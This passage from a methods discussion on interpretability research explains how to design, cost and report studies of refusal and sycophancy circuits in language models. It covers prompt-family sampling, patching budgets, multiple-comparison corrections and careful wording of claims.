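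Keeping only the components that appear every time can be too strict. *CIRCUS* (2026) kept only those that appeared in all 25 of its search configurations. The best single configuration for each prompt performed better than this consensus on 44 of 50 prompts in Gemma and 14 of 20 in Llama, although researchers could identify it only in hindsight.

If the purpose is to steer the model, agreement between steering vectors may matter more than agreement between components. When Saadatinia and colleagues redrew their prompts, the sycophancy circuits overlapped less in their edges than the toxicity circuits did, but their steering vectors were more similar, with a cosine of 0.97 for sycophancy and 0.90 for toxicity.

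### Cost and multiple comparisons

The number of prompts in a crossed design grows quickly. Two types of refusal, eight phrasings and two comparison sets make 32 combinations, or 1,600 pairs of prompts at 50 pairs each. Exact patching of 1,152 heads would take about 1.8 million runs of the model. Attribution patching needs only 4,800 forward and backward passes in total, and a second output measure adds 1,600 backward passes. Researchers could then use exact patching on a shortlist of 50 heads, which would take 80,000 runs.

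Researchers should store each prompt's scores separately. They can then compare split halves, draw bootstrap resamples, and calculate selection frequencies and weighted overlaps without further runs. This does not work for methods that train a mask or prune edges one after another, because those methods have to repeat the whole search for each new set of prompts.

A small pilot can show where to spend the budget. If a new family costs *c<sub>f</sub>* to write and check, and each prompt costs *c<sub>p</sub>* to run, the variance formula gives the most efficient number of prompts per family as

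$$n = \frac{\sigma_w}{\sigma_b}\sqrt{\frac{c_f}{c_p}}.$$

With the standard deviations used earlier, *n* is 25 if a family takes the same resources as 100 prompts. Sixteen families of 25 prompts then give a standard error of 0.056, compared with 0.065 for ten families of 100 using the same total resources. Messing found similar diminishing returns on the safety benchmark. Using three prompt wordings and three judges instead of one of each reduced the standard error by 49 per cent but took nine times the resources. The full design took 120 times the resources and reduced the standard error by only another 5 per cent.

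Testing 1,152 heads at the 5 per cent level would produce about 58 false positives if none of them affected the behaviour. The top 20 heads' scores are also likely to be too high, because the search favours heads that happened to score high in that sample. Measuring their effects on the held-out families removes this bias.

The number of comparisons between families also grows quickly, since ten families make 45 pairs. Researchers can avoid testing every pair by choosing one main comparison in advance, such as whether overlap is lower between refusal types than within them. To test it, they can swap the labels of the two types within randomly chosen phrasings and recalculate the difference. Five phrasings allow only 16 distinct arrangements, so the *p*-value cannot fall below about 0.06, however large the effect is. Eight phrasings allow 128, so the minimum is below 0.01.

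Choosing the design in advance also prevents researchers from trying many combinations and reporting the most striking one. Messing cites a reanalysis of studies that used language models to label data. In that reanalysis, deliberate choices of model and prompt could reverse the direction of 68 per cent of statistically significant effects. Foo and Lee fixed their lists of refusal and compliance words before running any intervention.

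### Wording the claim

Sheng and Fu argue that a claim about a circuit should specify which circuit the researchers report, how they extracted it and how they compared it with others. For a claim about refusal, readers also need the prompts, the number of families, the share of prompts discarded, the rule for ties and the results for every combination in the design, including those where the effect disappeared.

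The title and abstract should claim no more than the design supports. *The generalizability crisis* (2020) argues that psychologists often draw broad verbal conclusions from statistics that apply only to their own stimuli and tasks. Westfall and colleagues illustrate this with two possible titles for one brain-imaging paper, one about nouns and verbs and the other about the six words in the experiment. Researchers who study 128 harmful orders have a similar choice between "heads that cause refusal" and "heads that cause refusal of harmful orders". To justify the broader title, they need to test other phrasings and other types of refusal, and several models if the claim is about language models in general.
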